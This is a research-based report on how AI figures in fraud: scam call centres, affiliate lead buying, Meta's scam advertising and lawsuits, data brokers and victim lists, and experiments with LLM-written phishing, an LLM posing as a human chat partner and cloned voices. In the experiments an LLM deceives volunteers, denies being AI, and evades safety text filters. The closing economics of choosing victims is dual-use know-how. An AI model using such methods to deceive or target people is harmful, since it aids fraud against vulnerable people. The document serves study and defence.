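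Other members complained that AI had made their work harder. They thought people had become warier of automated messages, and that some potential victims now preferred romantic chatbots. The researchers can't tell from forum posts how often either was true, because a member who has lost customers may blame AI when the real cause is a bad profile or too many competitors.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the use of AI in consumer and corporate fraud appears to be confined to more professional operations. They infer this mainly from its absence on the forums, which are open to anyone. They acknowledge that this evidence leaves out invitation-only groups and people who communicate privately, but argue that if AI were transforming crime, tools and guides for it would also be sold publicly. This argument is good for small operators who buy what they need, but weaker for the romance-baiting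 syndicates, which have their own software teams and AI specialists and would have little reason to shop on an open forum or explain their methods there.

The researchers also criticize exaggerated claims about AI, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic". Gressel and colleagues lean toward greater concern. The two groups' findings are compatible because they studied different people. A large compound can have hundreds of workers using ChatGPT every day while a lone fraudster on a forum struggles to make money with it.

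### Whether AI chose the victims

None of these sources shows an AI system deciding whom a scammer should contact, keep or drop. Call center agents asked the questions and recorded the answers themselves, while workers in the compounds gathered information and their teams decided whom to pursue. OpenAI and the forum researchers describe AI mainly as a tool for producing text, images, voices and code. Advertising platforms do use software to select who sees a scam ad, but the scammers don't run that software.

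How much this absence means depends on what each source could have revealed. The forum study is weak evidence, because a gang that had found a profitable way to rank victims would be unlikely to publish it. The Scam Empire files are stronger evidence, since they include the database where victim scores would probably appear. But those files end in early 2025, and reporters were mainly looking for evidence of fraud, who was behind it and where the money went. They could have overlooked a column of scores or not thought it worth mentioning.

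The interviews are perhaps the best evidence for the period they cover, because the workers themselves both used the chatbot and screened victims. To get a draft reply, they sometimes pasted an entire conversation with a victim into ChatGPT, including what the person had revealed about work, family and savings. They could have added one sentence asking whether the person was worth pursuing. The study doesn't report that anyone did, and workers had little reason to ask if their team leader had already decided.

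## Where scammers get names

The agents in the Scam Empire call centers asked people about their age, work and savings, but other companies had found those people and supplied their phone numbers. Scammers call a possible victim's contact details a lead, a term marketers use for a possible customer's. They can get leads from advertisements, data brokers, or lists of people who have answered or paid a scammer before. There is good evidence that AI-enabled scams get leads from advertisements, but the evidence on brokers and victim lists comes mainly from postal frauds that ended before voice cloning was cheap.

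### From an advertisement to a call center

Scammers paid a marketing firm called Zeus Media at least €1,000 for the details of a Spanish architect in her 40s. In late October 2023, she saw a fake clip in which the television host Pablo Motos seemed to let slip that €250 put into a certain platform would gradually grow. She lost €400,000, most of it from selling land she had inherited from her mother. In *Cyprus call centre served as hub in fraud ring*, Cosma, Mavroudis and colleagues traced the sale of her details through the scammers' leaked accounts.

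Zeus Media is an affiliate marketer, a firm that advertises other companies' products and earns a fee for the customers it brings in. Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes how the larger of the two call-center groups used such firms. The group listed its fake investments with an online tracking service, along with the countries and languages it wanted and the fee it would pay. Affiliates then ran advertisements under generic names such as "Quantum AI". When someone filled in the form behind an advertisement, the service recorded which affiliate had brought them and passed their details to the call center. The affiliate was paid only if that person made a first deposit, usually about €250. Hundreds of affiliates took part, but 20 to 25 did most of the recruiting.

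The usual fee was about $1,000. According to Qurium (2025), an affiliate got $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard, because the call centers expected people in some countries to have more money. Qurium doesn't mention a higher fee for someone older or richer. Affiliates therefore had a reason to look in wealthy countries for anybody who would deposit €250, and it was up to the agents to find out what else that person owned.

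Only one registrant in 14 made a deposit, so the call centers were paying about $70 for each name and number. Qurium attributes the high fee to an expected average deposit of at least $14,000 per victim. That estimate may be too high, because the totals for the whole leak average less than $9,000 per victim. Qurium also estimates that affiliates received at least a tenth of the stolen money, which fits the lower average better. The call centers could easily afford the fee at either average.

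*Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* (Stocks, Mannering and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Swedish Television with two journalists whose faces scammers had used in advertisements. They used false identities to fill in forms behind scam ads on Facebook, and callers soon phoned to help them sign up. One caller said he was in London but was in Estonia.

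The same article connects this route to AI through a British victim it calls Mark, who said it all started when he watched a video of the television presenter Ben Fogle trading. The reporters describe the video as a deepfake. Mark signed up for a fake trading platform and lost at least £25,000. His calls with the scammers are among the leaked recordings, which are unusually good evidence of what happened after he gave his details, but the evidence for the video is his own memory. Fogle's lawyers looked for the supposed footage and never found it.

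Fogle's lawyers couldn't find the advertisements either, so he concluded that the scammers had targeted his social media followers. But his mother, who doesn't use Facebook, also fell for the ads. Qurium found that affiliates used software to hide the real content of their ads from outsiders, which would explain just as well why the lawyers couldn't find them.

The evidence of deepfakes is firmer in other advertising campaigns. Cavaglieri, in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, cites research by the firm Fenimore Harper on an investment scam that used deepfakes of the British politician Keir Starmer. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 ads in one month. If they earned the fees that the Scam Empire call centers paid, fewer than 30 first deposits would have covered the cost.

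### What Meta's staff wrote about scam advertisements

Affiliates most often bought advertisements on social media, where the platform's software determines who sees them. Reuters obtained internal documents that describe the results at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Pulitzer Prizes have republished the Reuters stories, by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham.

In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. The estimate counts every time an ad was shown, and comes to four or five a day for each of Meta's more than three billion daily users. Reuters doesn't report how many of these ads used AI. Many were for fake shops or banned medical products, which don't need a deepfake. But in April 2025 staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account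 posing as Canada's prime minister. Shortly afterwards, Judy Skene saw the Mark Carney video that led her to lose about C$900,000, although nothing connects her case to that account.

Meta staff noted that people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because the software that personalizes ads is designed to match each user's interests. One click can therefore expose a person to more scams, including some from unconnected scammers, even if nobody sells their name. Reuters gives no figure for how many more scam ads a click brings.

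Meta also let many advertisers it suspected of fraud keep running ads. It banned them only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. The company said the surcharge was meant to make them less competitive, and that scam reports fell in tests. A scammer who expects thousands of dollars from each victim may pay the surcharge anyway.

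Horwitz tested the system with about $300 and an advertisement promising a return of 10 percent a week. He had to choose the countries where the ad would run, and Meta's software then showed it to more than 20,000 people. More than three dozen got in touch, including a man in North Carolina who had seen the ad while "up all night looking for work". Horwitz hadn't asked for the ad to be shown to unemployed people. The software may have shown it to the man because of what he was doing online that night, or he may have been one of the few viewers desperate enough to reply.

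If one in 14 of those who replied had made a first deposit, the ad would have produced two or three victims and earned an affiliate $2,000 or $3,000. The comparison is rough because sending a question takes less commitment than filling in a registration form.

Where people live also affects how many scam ads they see. Taiwan and Singapore require Meta to verify advertisers' identities, and Meta found in tests that verification immediately cut scam ads there by as much as 29 percent. But its software then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and staff wrote that the harm would move to those countries as well.

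Advertisers can also learn names without using a form. In *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises* (2026), researchers ran their own ads on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Meta showed them the usernames of people who commented on an ad or reacted to it, for example with a "like". An advertiser who aimed an ad at retired people in one city would learn that each of these users was probably retired and living there. A scammer could then write to them directly, but the researchers were testing privacy and didn't show that any scammer had done so.

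### Meta's reply and the lawsuits

Meta told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". It called its internal estimate that a tenth of its 2024 revenue came from ads for scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive", but declined to give a corrected figure. It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. Meta later said it had removed 159 million scam ads in a year. That figure can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, because it counts ads, not how often people saw them. In the replies Reuters quotes, Meta doesn't dispute that people who click on scam ads see more of them.

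In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta, alleging that the company deliberately showed more scam ads to vulnerable users, such as those who had clicked on suspicious links before (KTVU, *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*). Meta replied that the suit relied on Reuters reporting that "distorts our motives" (Fortune, 2026).

In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over the ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta knowingly used its data to help advertisers find the people most likely to respond to fraud. The announcement attributes much of this to Reuters, but the note about clicks supports a weaker claim, because software that shows gardening tools to people who click on them will do the same with fake investments, even if nobody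 intended it. Meta could still have changed the software once its staff noticed the effect. Horwitz and Paul (2026) reported in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the company called the suit "unfounded".

A private lawsuit from November 2026 claims that Meta's software showed a scam victim ads for recovering lost cryptocurrency, according to *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026). Sean Evans says he invested about $50,000 after seeing a Facebook ad, and that the recovery ads began after he realized it was a scam. Some of these ads appeared to come from a real law firm and included AI-generated videos of its lawyers. Evans kept paying a man who posed as one of them, and says he lost $800,000 across the two scams.

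If his account is right, the advertising software picked him out for the second scammer, who didn't have to buy a victim list. But Evans may also have searched online for help, which would be a more ordinary explanation for the ads. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California has already dismissed two other proposed class actions over scam ads, ruling that federal securities law bars such claims.

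On December 3, 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam ads that had been shown billions of times in the European Union (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission specifically mentions AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of Meta's worldwide annual revenue.

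### Data brokers and fraudulent letters

A data broker collects information about people, mostly from other companies, and sells or rents it. In 2020 and 2021, the US Justice Department concluded criminal cases against three marketing companies that supplied names to mail fraudsters. The largest, Epsilon, agreed in January 2021 to pay $150 million. It admitted that between 2008 and 2017, employees in one of its units sold data on more than 30 million people to fraudulent mailers, who sent out false sweepstakes prizes, astrological readings and similar offers. KBM Group settled a similar case for $42 million in June 2021. Macromark, a smaller firm that arranged the rental of mailing lists, pleaded guilty in 2020.

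Epsilon used data on people's past purchases and responses to predict who would answer a client's next mailing. Honest companies choose recipients the same way. But when the client is a fraudster, the people most likely to answer are the most likely victims, so a broker can find them without looking for gullible or lonely people. Meta's software has a similar effect when it learns from clicks.

*Bilking the Elderly, With a Corporate Assist*, a 2007 New York Times article by Charles Duhigg, described lists that the data broker infoUSA had advertised. One, "Suffering Seniors", named 4.7 million people with illnesses such as cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Another listed gamblers over 55 and described them as "gullible".

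In the Epsilon case, predictive software helped choose the victims, but the frauds were printed letters that didn't need AI. None of the three prosecutions involved a cloned voice or a deepfake. Brokers' data would suit a distress scam, because people-search websites sell phone numbers with the names of likely relatives. The caller could have found the name of Gary Schildhorn's son on such a site, though nobody traced the source.

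American rules on data brokers are patchy. In December 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers like credit bureaus, which may sell personal data only for certain purposes. It did so partly because scammers buy such data, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A 2024 federal law bars brokers from selling sensitive data to buyers controlled by countries such as China and Russia, but it may not stop a sale to a call center in the country of Georgia.

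California's Delete Act goes further by letting residents tell every registered broker to erase their data with a single request. Brokers must start processing these requests in August 2026. The law protects only Californians who make a request, and it doesn't affect lists that scammers have already bought.

### Lists of earlier victims

Victim lists, which fraudsters and police often call "suckers lists", name people who have already answered or paid a scammer. According to the FTC, they can include addresses, phone numbers and how much each person lost. A buyer can therefore see who has paid before and perhaps judge how much to ask for.

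Mail fraudsters traded these lists among themselves. For about 20 years, Patrice Runner ran a scheme that sent Americans nearly identical letters, made to look personal, in the name of a French psychic, Maria Duval. More than 1.3 million people paid a total of over $175 million. Runner was convicted in 2023. According to the Justice Department, he and his partners rented and swapped mailing lists with other mail fraud schemes. Many of the people on the lists were elderly or otherwise vulnerable. Anyone who paid once received dozens more letters.

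Brokers also took part in this trade, so their lists aren't always distinct from victim lists. A list of people who have bought from a mailer is a victim list if the mailer is a fraudster, but a broker who rents it out may describe it only as a list of buyers.

In Britain, the National Trading Standards Scams Team has collected seized victim lists with hundreds of thousands of names and passed them to local officers, who visit the people listed. The team put the victims' average age at about 75. That is much older than the Spanish architect, but it isn't evidence that scammers in general prefer people of that age, because the lists came largely from postal frauds and older people are probably more likely to answer letters. A list compiled from Facebook advertisements would probably have a different average age.

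Officers also found people who didn't think of themselves as victims and were still waiting for their prize. Seized lists record payments, so they include these people, whom complaint figures leave out. The payment records also make the lists useful for studying how often people pay again.

These postal cases didn't involve AI-generated voices or video. A victim list would be just as useful to a scammer with a voice clone, but the prosecutions are not evidence that anyone has used them together. Scammers who use AI may have less need to buy a list. The "recovery department" in the Scam Empire call centers could use the center's own customer database. The scammers who posed as staff of the FBI's complaint center found some of their targets by joining online groups for fraud victims and pretending to be victims themselves.

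## Experiments on personalized messages, cloned voices and automated conversation

AI could help scammers get people to respond by making an email, a voice or a conversation more convincing. Researchers have tested all three on volunteers and university staff. Because the researchers decide who receives which message, they can separate how people respond from how often scammers contact them, which isn't possible with complaint figures. But the experiments can't show whom real scammers would have picked.

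### Personalized email to university staff

The largest experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university. Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into opening a link or giving away information. Software searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. An LLM wrote individual emails to 3,310 of these people, and a senior security researcher wrote individual emails to another 100 by hand. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by an LLM.

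Staff clicked on the link in 10.0 percent of the LLM's personalized emails and 24.2 percent of the researcher's. The rate for generic emails was 3.9 percent, and it made little difference who had written them. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, while the LLM took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about three cents each.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost tripled the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less, possibly because some of their accounts were inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

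| Public information about the recipient | Personalized by LLM | Generic, by LLM | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the personalized emails that arrived had a click rate of about 10.4 percent, compared with roughly 6 percent for the generic ones. The 10.0 percent figure also counts emails that never arrived. Personalization increased clicks by about three-quarters, but this estimate is rough because each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people, and three or four more clicks would change it noticeably.

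Personalization made almost no difference for the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues think the LLM paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete facts that make an email seem personal. Their measurements point that way, but the differences are small. The typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent in a shorter one. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles tend to be senior academics, who often get flattering invitations from strangers and have learned to ignore them. The researchers collected no demographic data that could test this.

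The emails also covered different topics. The personalized ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and possible collaborations. The generic email written by a person was a password warning much like those in the university's earlier security training, and the LLM's generic email was an invitation to a staff survey. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have been due to a more appealing topic rather than the personal details.

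The click rates are probably lower than a scammer would get from people who had no warning, because a week before the first emails, the university told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this may not have raised the rates much, since the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

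The result for the handwritten emails is less precise because only 99 arrived, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent. Even 17 percent is well above the LLM's rate, so the researcher who wrote them all clearly did better, but another writer might not have.

### A smaller experiment with much higher click rates

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that phishing emails personalized by an LLM worked as well as one written by human experts. The study divided 101 volunteers into four groups. In the control group, which got an email adapted from ordinary spam, 12 percent clicked a link. The rate was 54 percent for an email written by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an LLM personalized without human help, and 56 percent for LLM emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

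The two experiments found different click rates and reached different conclusions about whether an LLM can match a human expert. The difference in click rates comes largely from who took part. Heiding's volunteers had signed up at universities to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. They had a reason to open email from strangers, whereas the German staff had just been told to distrust it. Even the control email in Heiding's experiment had three times the click rate of the generic emails in Germany.

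The volunteers also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. The software collected accurate and sufficient information in 88 percent of cases. A scammer who starts with only an email address would probably do worse, especially with common names. Some volunteers happened to be looking for the kind of opportunity the emails offered. One wrote that they were applying for similar research programs.

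The second disagreement is partly because "human expert" meant different things in the studies. In Germany, the researcher studied each recipient for about five minutes and wrote an individual email. Heiding's experts wrote one email about a research project broad enough to appeal to people in many fields, while the LLM wrote to each person about their own work, so Heiding's result doesn't show that an LLM can match an expert who has studied the recipient.

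The experts' 54 percent is also unreliable because the link displayed incorrectly in 11 of their 24 emails. Yet 72 percent of the people who got those emails clicked, which leaves about five clicks among the other 13 recipients, or 38 percent. The groups are so small that the difference could easily be chance. The LLM's own rate of 54 percent comes from about 25 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 35 to 71 percent.

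The quality of the models probably mattered too. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models from 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used smaller ones on their own computers for privacy reasons. ChatGPT produced better profiles when Czybik and colleagues tried it on a few consenting people. Models have improved a great deal since both experiments, so the gap between the LLM and the human writer in Germany may well be smaller now.

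The German rates better indicate how people respond to unexpected emails, because the recipients hadn't volunteered. Heiding's rates are closer to the highest a scammer could get, because the recipients expected messages and had said what interested them.

### Personal details that help and details that hurt

Neither experiment shows which personal details persuade people. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 working Americans for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. An LLM then wrote phishing emails using varying amounts of this information, and the participants said what they would do with each one.

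When the email mentioned only the employer, participants said they would open the link 31.9 percent of the time. The figure was about 36 percent when the email added their name and job title, with or without their duties, and 43.0 percent when the LLM was also given information about a coworker and a project. Only the emails written with all of this information did clearly better than those that mentioned only the employer.

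Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant got an email about lesson plans and said, "I don't do lesson plans." The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so these mistakes came from the LLM's guesses about their work. A scammer who takes facts from old web pages would make more mistakes. Such mistakes may help explain why long profiles were of so little use in Germany, since an LLM with more material has more chances to get something wrong.

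The percentages are weak evidence of real behavior, because participants knew that every email was fake and nothing happened if they chose to open the link. Nearly a third said they would click even on the most basic version, about eight times the actual click rate for generic emails in Germany. The comparison between versions is more useful, because the same people judged all of them.

Participants who didn't want to click were also less likely to report the more personal emails. They would have reported 37 percent of the most basic emails and 28 percent of the most detailed, and they deleted more of the detailed ones instead. If people do the same with real messages, complaint figures will underrepresent the best-researched scams even when those scams fail.

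Francia and colleagues found no sign that age affected the answers, but their participants were all employed and no older than 69. In a 2025 test by Reuters and Heiding, about 11 percent of 108 senior volunteers clicked on phishing emails written by AI. This doesn't show that older people are more cautious than Heiding's university volunteers, because the emails were different and the test had no younger group for comparison. Each volunteer also got several emails, so the click rate per email was probably lower.

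### A week of conversation with an AI partner

In a week-long experiment that accompanied their interviews, Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could build trust through conversation. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp. One was actually an LLM posing as a human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

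Ten of the 22 people in the final analysis (46 percent) agreed to the LLM's request, and four (18 percent) agreed to the human partner's. This difference is suggestive at best. Everyone had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both requests, which the percentages don't show. Chance would produce so large a difference only about 3 percent of the time if the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's, but about 18 percent of the time if nobody agreed to both.

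The human and the LLM also made different requests. The human suggested a puzzle app and the LLM a productivity app, and each gave a different reason. A volunteer with no interest in puzzles might have refused the human's request but installed a productivity app for either partner. Swapping the requests for half the volunteers would have removed this problem.

Another ten people started the study but withdrew because of the time it took or a lack of interest. Their withdrawal affects the overall rates more than the comparison, since each of them would have chatted with both partners. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been 31 and 13 percent. The volunteers also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A stranger who gets a wrong-number text doesn't have to reply, so the experiment can't show how many people an LLM would keep talking.

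The evidence on trust is somewhat better. Volunteers rated the LLM higher overall on standard questionnaires, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The clearest differences were in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. They also sent the LLM 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Several volunteers described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

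The human partners may have been easy to beat. They were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work, whereas people in scam compounds have months of practice and work under threat. But scammers in compounds also handle many conversations at once, while an LLM can give attentive replies to hundreds of people without getting tired or bored. That advantage would probably carry over to real scams, though an experienced scammer might still be better at choosing when to ask for money.

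Few volunteers seriously suspected the LLM during the week. One asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. Choosing the more machine-like of two partners is also much easier than suspecting one without a hint.

Automated filters did even worse than the volunteers. Gressel and colleagues had an LLM write 250 week-long conversations based on the early stages of romance-baiting and ran them through three companies' tools for detecting harmful text. The tools correctly identified none of the conversations, since a friendly chat about someone's day contains nothing harmful until somebody mentions money.

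The experiment used only text. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites a separate experiment in which AI callers, run by a system called ViKing, deceived people into revealing sensitive information by phone. The callers didn't imitate anyone those people knew.

### How often listeners take a clone for the real speaker

In experiments with cloned voices, listeners mostly judge whether two recordings come from the same person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested 304 people this way in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using clones of 220 speakers the listeners had presumably never met. Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was AI-generated. Tang and Groh (2026) collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures in *VIPBench*. The table shows how often listeners judged that the two recordings came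 from the same person.

| What listeners compared | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two similar speakers | 11% | 26% |

In both experiments, listeners accepted the clone about five-sixths as often as they accepted a second real recording. Listeners in the later experiment also failed to match nearly a third of the real pairs, so its lower rates don't mean that clones have become worse. For that experiment, Tang and Groh took their recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different, while the speakers in the earlier experiment made all their recordings for a single collection.

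Some clones were much better than others. For about a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones, most listeners thought they were hearing someone else. A scammer can discard a bad clone before using it, so the average may understate how convincing the clones in real calls are.

Barrington's second group recognized only about 60 percent of the clones as AI and mistook a third of the real voices for AI. They did better with longer clips. In most studies, people detect clones with 60 to 80 percent accuracy, according to a review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found that clones sound realistic but not more human than real people. Other researchers had reported that AI-generated faces do seem more human than real ones.

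*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested only 22 people, who were correct 37.5 percent of the time, worse than chance. The AI voices were ready-made and did not imitate specific people. The participants' reasons are more informative than their score, because they listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. A parent who is sure that a voice was real because it was sobbing may be relying on the same kind of sign.

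In a distress scam, the victim usually knows the imitated voice well and compares the call with memory rather than with another recording. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones. In 78 percent of their trials, the listener hadn't identified the public figure, so most of their results are about unfamiliar voices. The results are therefore more relevant to calls from a fake official, like the one to Massimo Moratti, than to calls from someone posing as the victim's daughter.

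There is little evidence on familiar voices, and it is mixed. The review describes an experiment in which participants correctly recognized the clone of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases. But a student knows a professor's voice less well than a mother knows her child's. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people heard an animated character speak in the cloned voice of someone they knew. Many noticed the likeness but stressed how the voice differed from the original. They were calm and had time to think, unlike a parent on the phone with a supposed kidnapper.

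None of these experiments played parents a clone of their own frightened child, and an ethics board would probably not allow it. Listeners compared voices speaking normally. Crying might make a clone less accurate, but it also distorts the real voice, so the listener has less to compare the clone with. In 2023, Farid doubted that software could imitate a terrified child. Two years later, he was one of the researchers who found clones of calm speech very convincing.

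The last row of the table also matters for calls without AI. Listeners mistook two different people for the same person between 11 and 26 percent of the time. The rate for a parent hearing a random stranger would be lower, because the researchers deliberately paired similar speakers and a parent should be better at recognizing their own child. Still, a gang that uses the same sobbing woman's voice on many parents needs only a few of them to mistake it for their daughter's.

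### Who becomes worth approaching

The German researcher could write to about 70 people in an eight-hour day at seven minutes per email. A scammer working at that pace should choose targets carefully and favor people who look rich, but has little reason to leave anyone out when each email costs three cents. The experiments therefore support Swartz's point that personalized scams no longer need a wealthy target, at least in terms of writing costs.

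In Germany, people with little or moderate public information about them clicked most often on the LLM's emails. A name, a job and a department may be enough to write a convincing message. Writing to such people would seldom have been worth an expert's time, but a scammer can use an LLM to write to thousands of them.

Who gets a personalized message depends partly on what information scammers can find. The German search found nothing on nearly half the staff. A teacher listed on her school's website might get an email about her own class, while a retired neighbor with no online presence gets a generic one. Scammers can fill some of these gaps with data from brokers or social media, so having no web page offers only limited protection.

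Voice cloning does less than email to widen the range of people scammers can target, because the scammer still has to match each recording with a relative's phone number, and relatives are the people most likely to notice mistakes. Software that searches the web for facts about someone could perhaps also look for their relatives.

Even when personalized emails are cheap to send, someone still has to deal with the replies, which could number 1,000 for every 10,000 emails. An LLM that can hold a conversation for a week would save much of that work, and scammers could then keep talking to the poor or doubtful people whom compound workers now drop. The experiment by Gressel and colleagues makes this plausible, though none of the insiders they interviewed reported it.

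### Why a click is not a payment

All the email experiments end when the recipient clicks, because researchers can't take people's money. Some people click out of curiosity or to check whether a message is genuine, then close the page when it asks for a card number. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link earns the scammer money, so they used conversion rates from ordinary online marketing. The median rate there is 2.35 percent, and rates range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent across industries.

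At the median rate, 1,000 LLM-personalized emails with the German click rate would lead to 104 clicks and two or three payments. The same number of generic emails to the same kind of people would lead to about 59 clicks and one or two payments. This assumes that both groups of clickers are equally likely to pay, which nobody has tested. Personalization may mainly attract people who are interested in the subject but would never send money to a stranger, in which case the roughly 45 extra clicks would bring the scammer hardly any more money. Or the personal details may also help persuade people to pay after they click, so that a larger share does.

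On one Scam Empire platform, 7 percent of the people who registered made a deposit. The share of people who pay after clicking is probably smaller, because a click takes much less commitment than filling in a form.

Installing a free app, as Gressel's volunteers did, is closer to joining a fake trading platform, but it still costs nothing. Ten people installed the app as a small favor to a partner they had known for a week, which doesn't show how many of them would have sent that partner $500.

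People can also come close to paying without being convinced. The Los Angeles police sergeant bargained over a ransom although he didn't recognize the voice, so he would have counted as not deceived in an experiment on voice recognition.

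## The economics of choosing targets, with and without AI

For every person who sends a scammer money, many others click or reply and then back out. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that the effort wasted on those people determines whom a scammer can profitably approach. He wanted to explain why scammers kept sending absurd emails about West African fortunes when a more believable story would surely have drawn more replies. His reasoning also helps to work out what might change if an AI system answered the replies.

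### Why a scam may be implausible on purpose

Most people find such emails comical, and Herley argues that this helps the scammer. Someone who laughs and deletes the email takes up none of the scammer's time. The same person might answer a subtler message, ask questions for two weeks and then refuse to send money. Herley calls such a person a false positive, the term for a false alarm in a detection system. An absurd story puts doubters off at the start, so the people who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

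Handling replies can take a lot of work. In Schneier on Security's *Interview with a Nigerian Internet Scammer*, a man called John says "kids" in his gang collected addresses and sent the first emails. They passed anyone who replied to a colleague, who built trust and asked for copies of identity documents. A third person then posed as a lawyer or shipping agent and demanded payment. According to Finextra's *interesting interview with 419er*, which condenses what appears to be the same interview, about 1 percent of the people contacted replied and perhaps 1 in 20 of those paid, so the gang dealt with about 19 people who paid nothing for each one who did. Nobody has verified John's identity. His gang also picked addresses by hand from particular online forums, so ordinary mass emails probably did worse.

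John's account also suggests a simpler reason for clumsy emails, which is that the gang's better English speakers only took over after someone had replied. But a clumsy email can put off doubters even if nobody wrote it that way on purpose, and scammers are likely to copy whatever has made money before.

### A worked example

Herley's argument can be written as a formula for the scammer's expected profit:

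N[d·t·G − (1−d)·f·C]

N is the number of people contacted, and d is the share of them who would pay if the scammer handled them well. A share t of those people reply and pay, and the scammer gains G from each. Of everyone else, a share f reply but never pay, and each of these replies costs the scammer C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer writes to 100,000 people, of whom 0.1 percent would pay, and gains $2,000 per victim. A convincing message catches 80 percent of the possible victims but also draws replies from 5 percent of everyone else, while a crude message catches 50 percent and draws replies from 0.5 percent.

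| | Convincing message | Crude message |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who never pay | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Money taken from victims | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit if each wasted reply costs $20 | $60,100 | $90,010 |
| Profit if each wasted reply costs $1 | $155,005 | about $99,500 |

The convincing message brings in $60,000 more from victims than the crude one, but it also draws replies from about 4,500 more people who never pay. If each of those replies costs the scammer $20 to handle, the total is about $90,000 and the crude message earns more. At $1 each, the total is $4,500 and the convincing message earns more. The two messages are equally profitable when a wasted reply costs about $13.

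The formula leaves out the cost of sending messages, which matters little for email. Czybik and colleagues spent three cents on each personalized email, and at that rate 100,000 would cost $3,000.

In one of Herley's examples, making possible victims ten times rarer cuts the number a scammer finds 1,000-fold. Rarity itself accounts for a factor of ten. The other factor of 100 comes from people who would have paid but whom the scammer can't profitably pursue, because he can't tell them apart from everyone else.

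The hypothetical scammer has the same problem. If only 0.01 percent of people would pay and each wasted reply costs $20, the scammer loses about $84,000 with the convincing message, but finds five victims and makes a $1 profit with the crude one.

Scammers in this position need to be very good at recognizing likely victims, but Herley points out that they can only learn this by finding a lot of them. This should favor large operations over someone starting alone, because operations such as the romance-baiting compounds can learn from thousands of conversations.

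### What the names of earlier payers are worth

Scammers can avoid much of this problem by starting with people who are more likely to pay. Suppose 5 percent of the people on a list of past victims would pay again, while only 0.1 percent of strangers would pay. With the convincing message and a cost of $20 per wasted reply, each name on the list is worth about $79, compared with $0.60 for a stranger's name.

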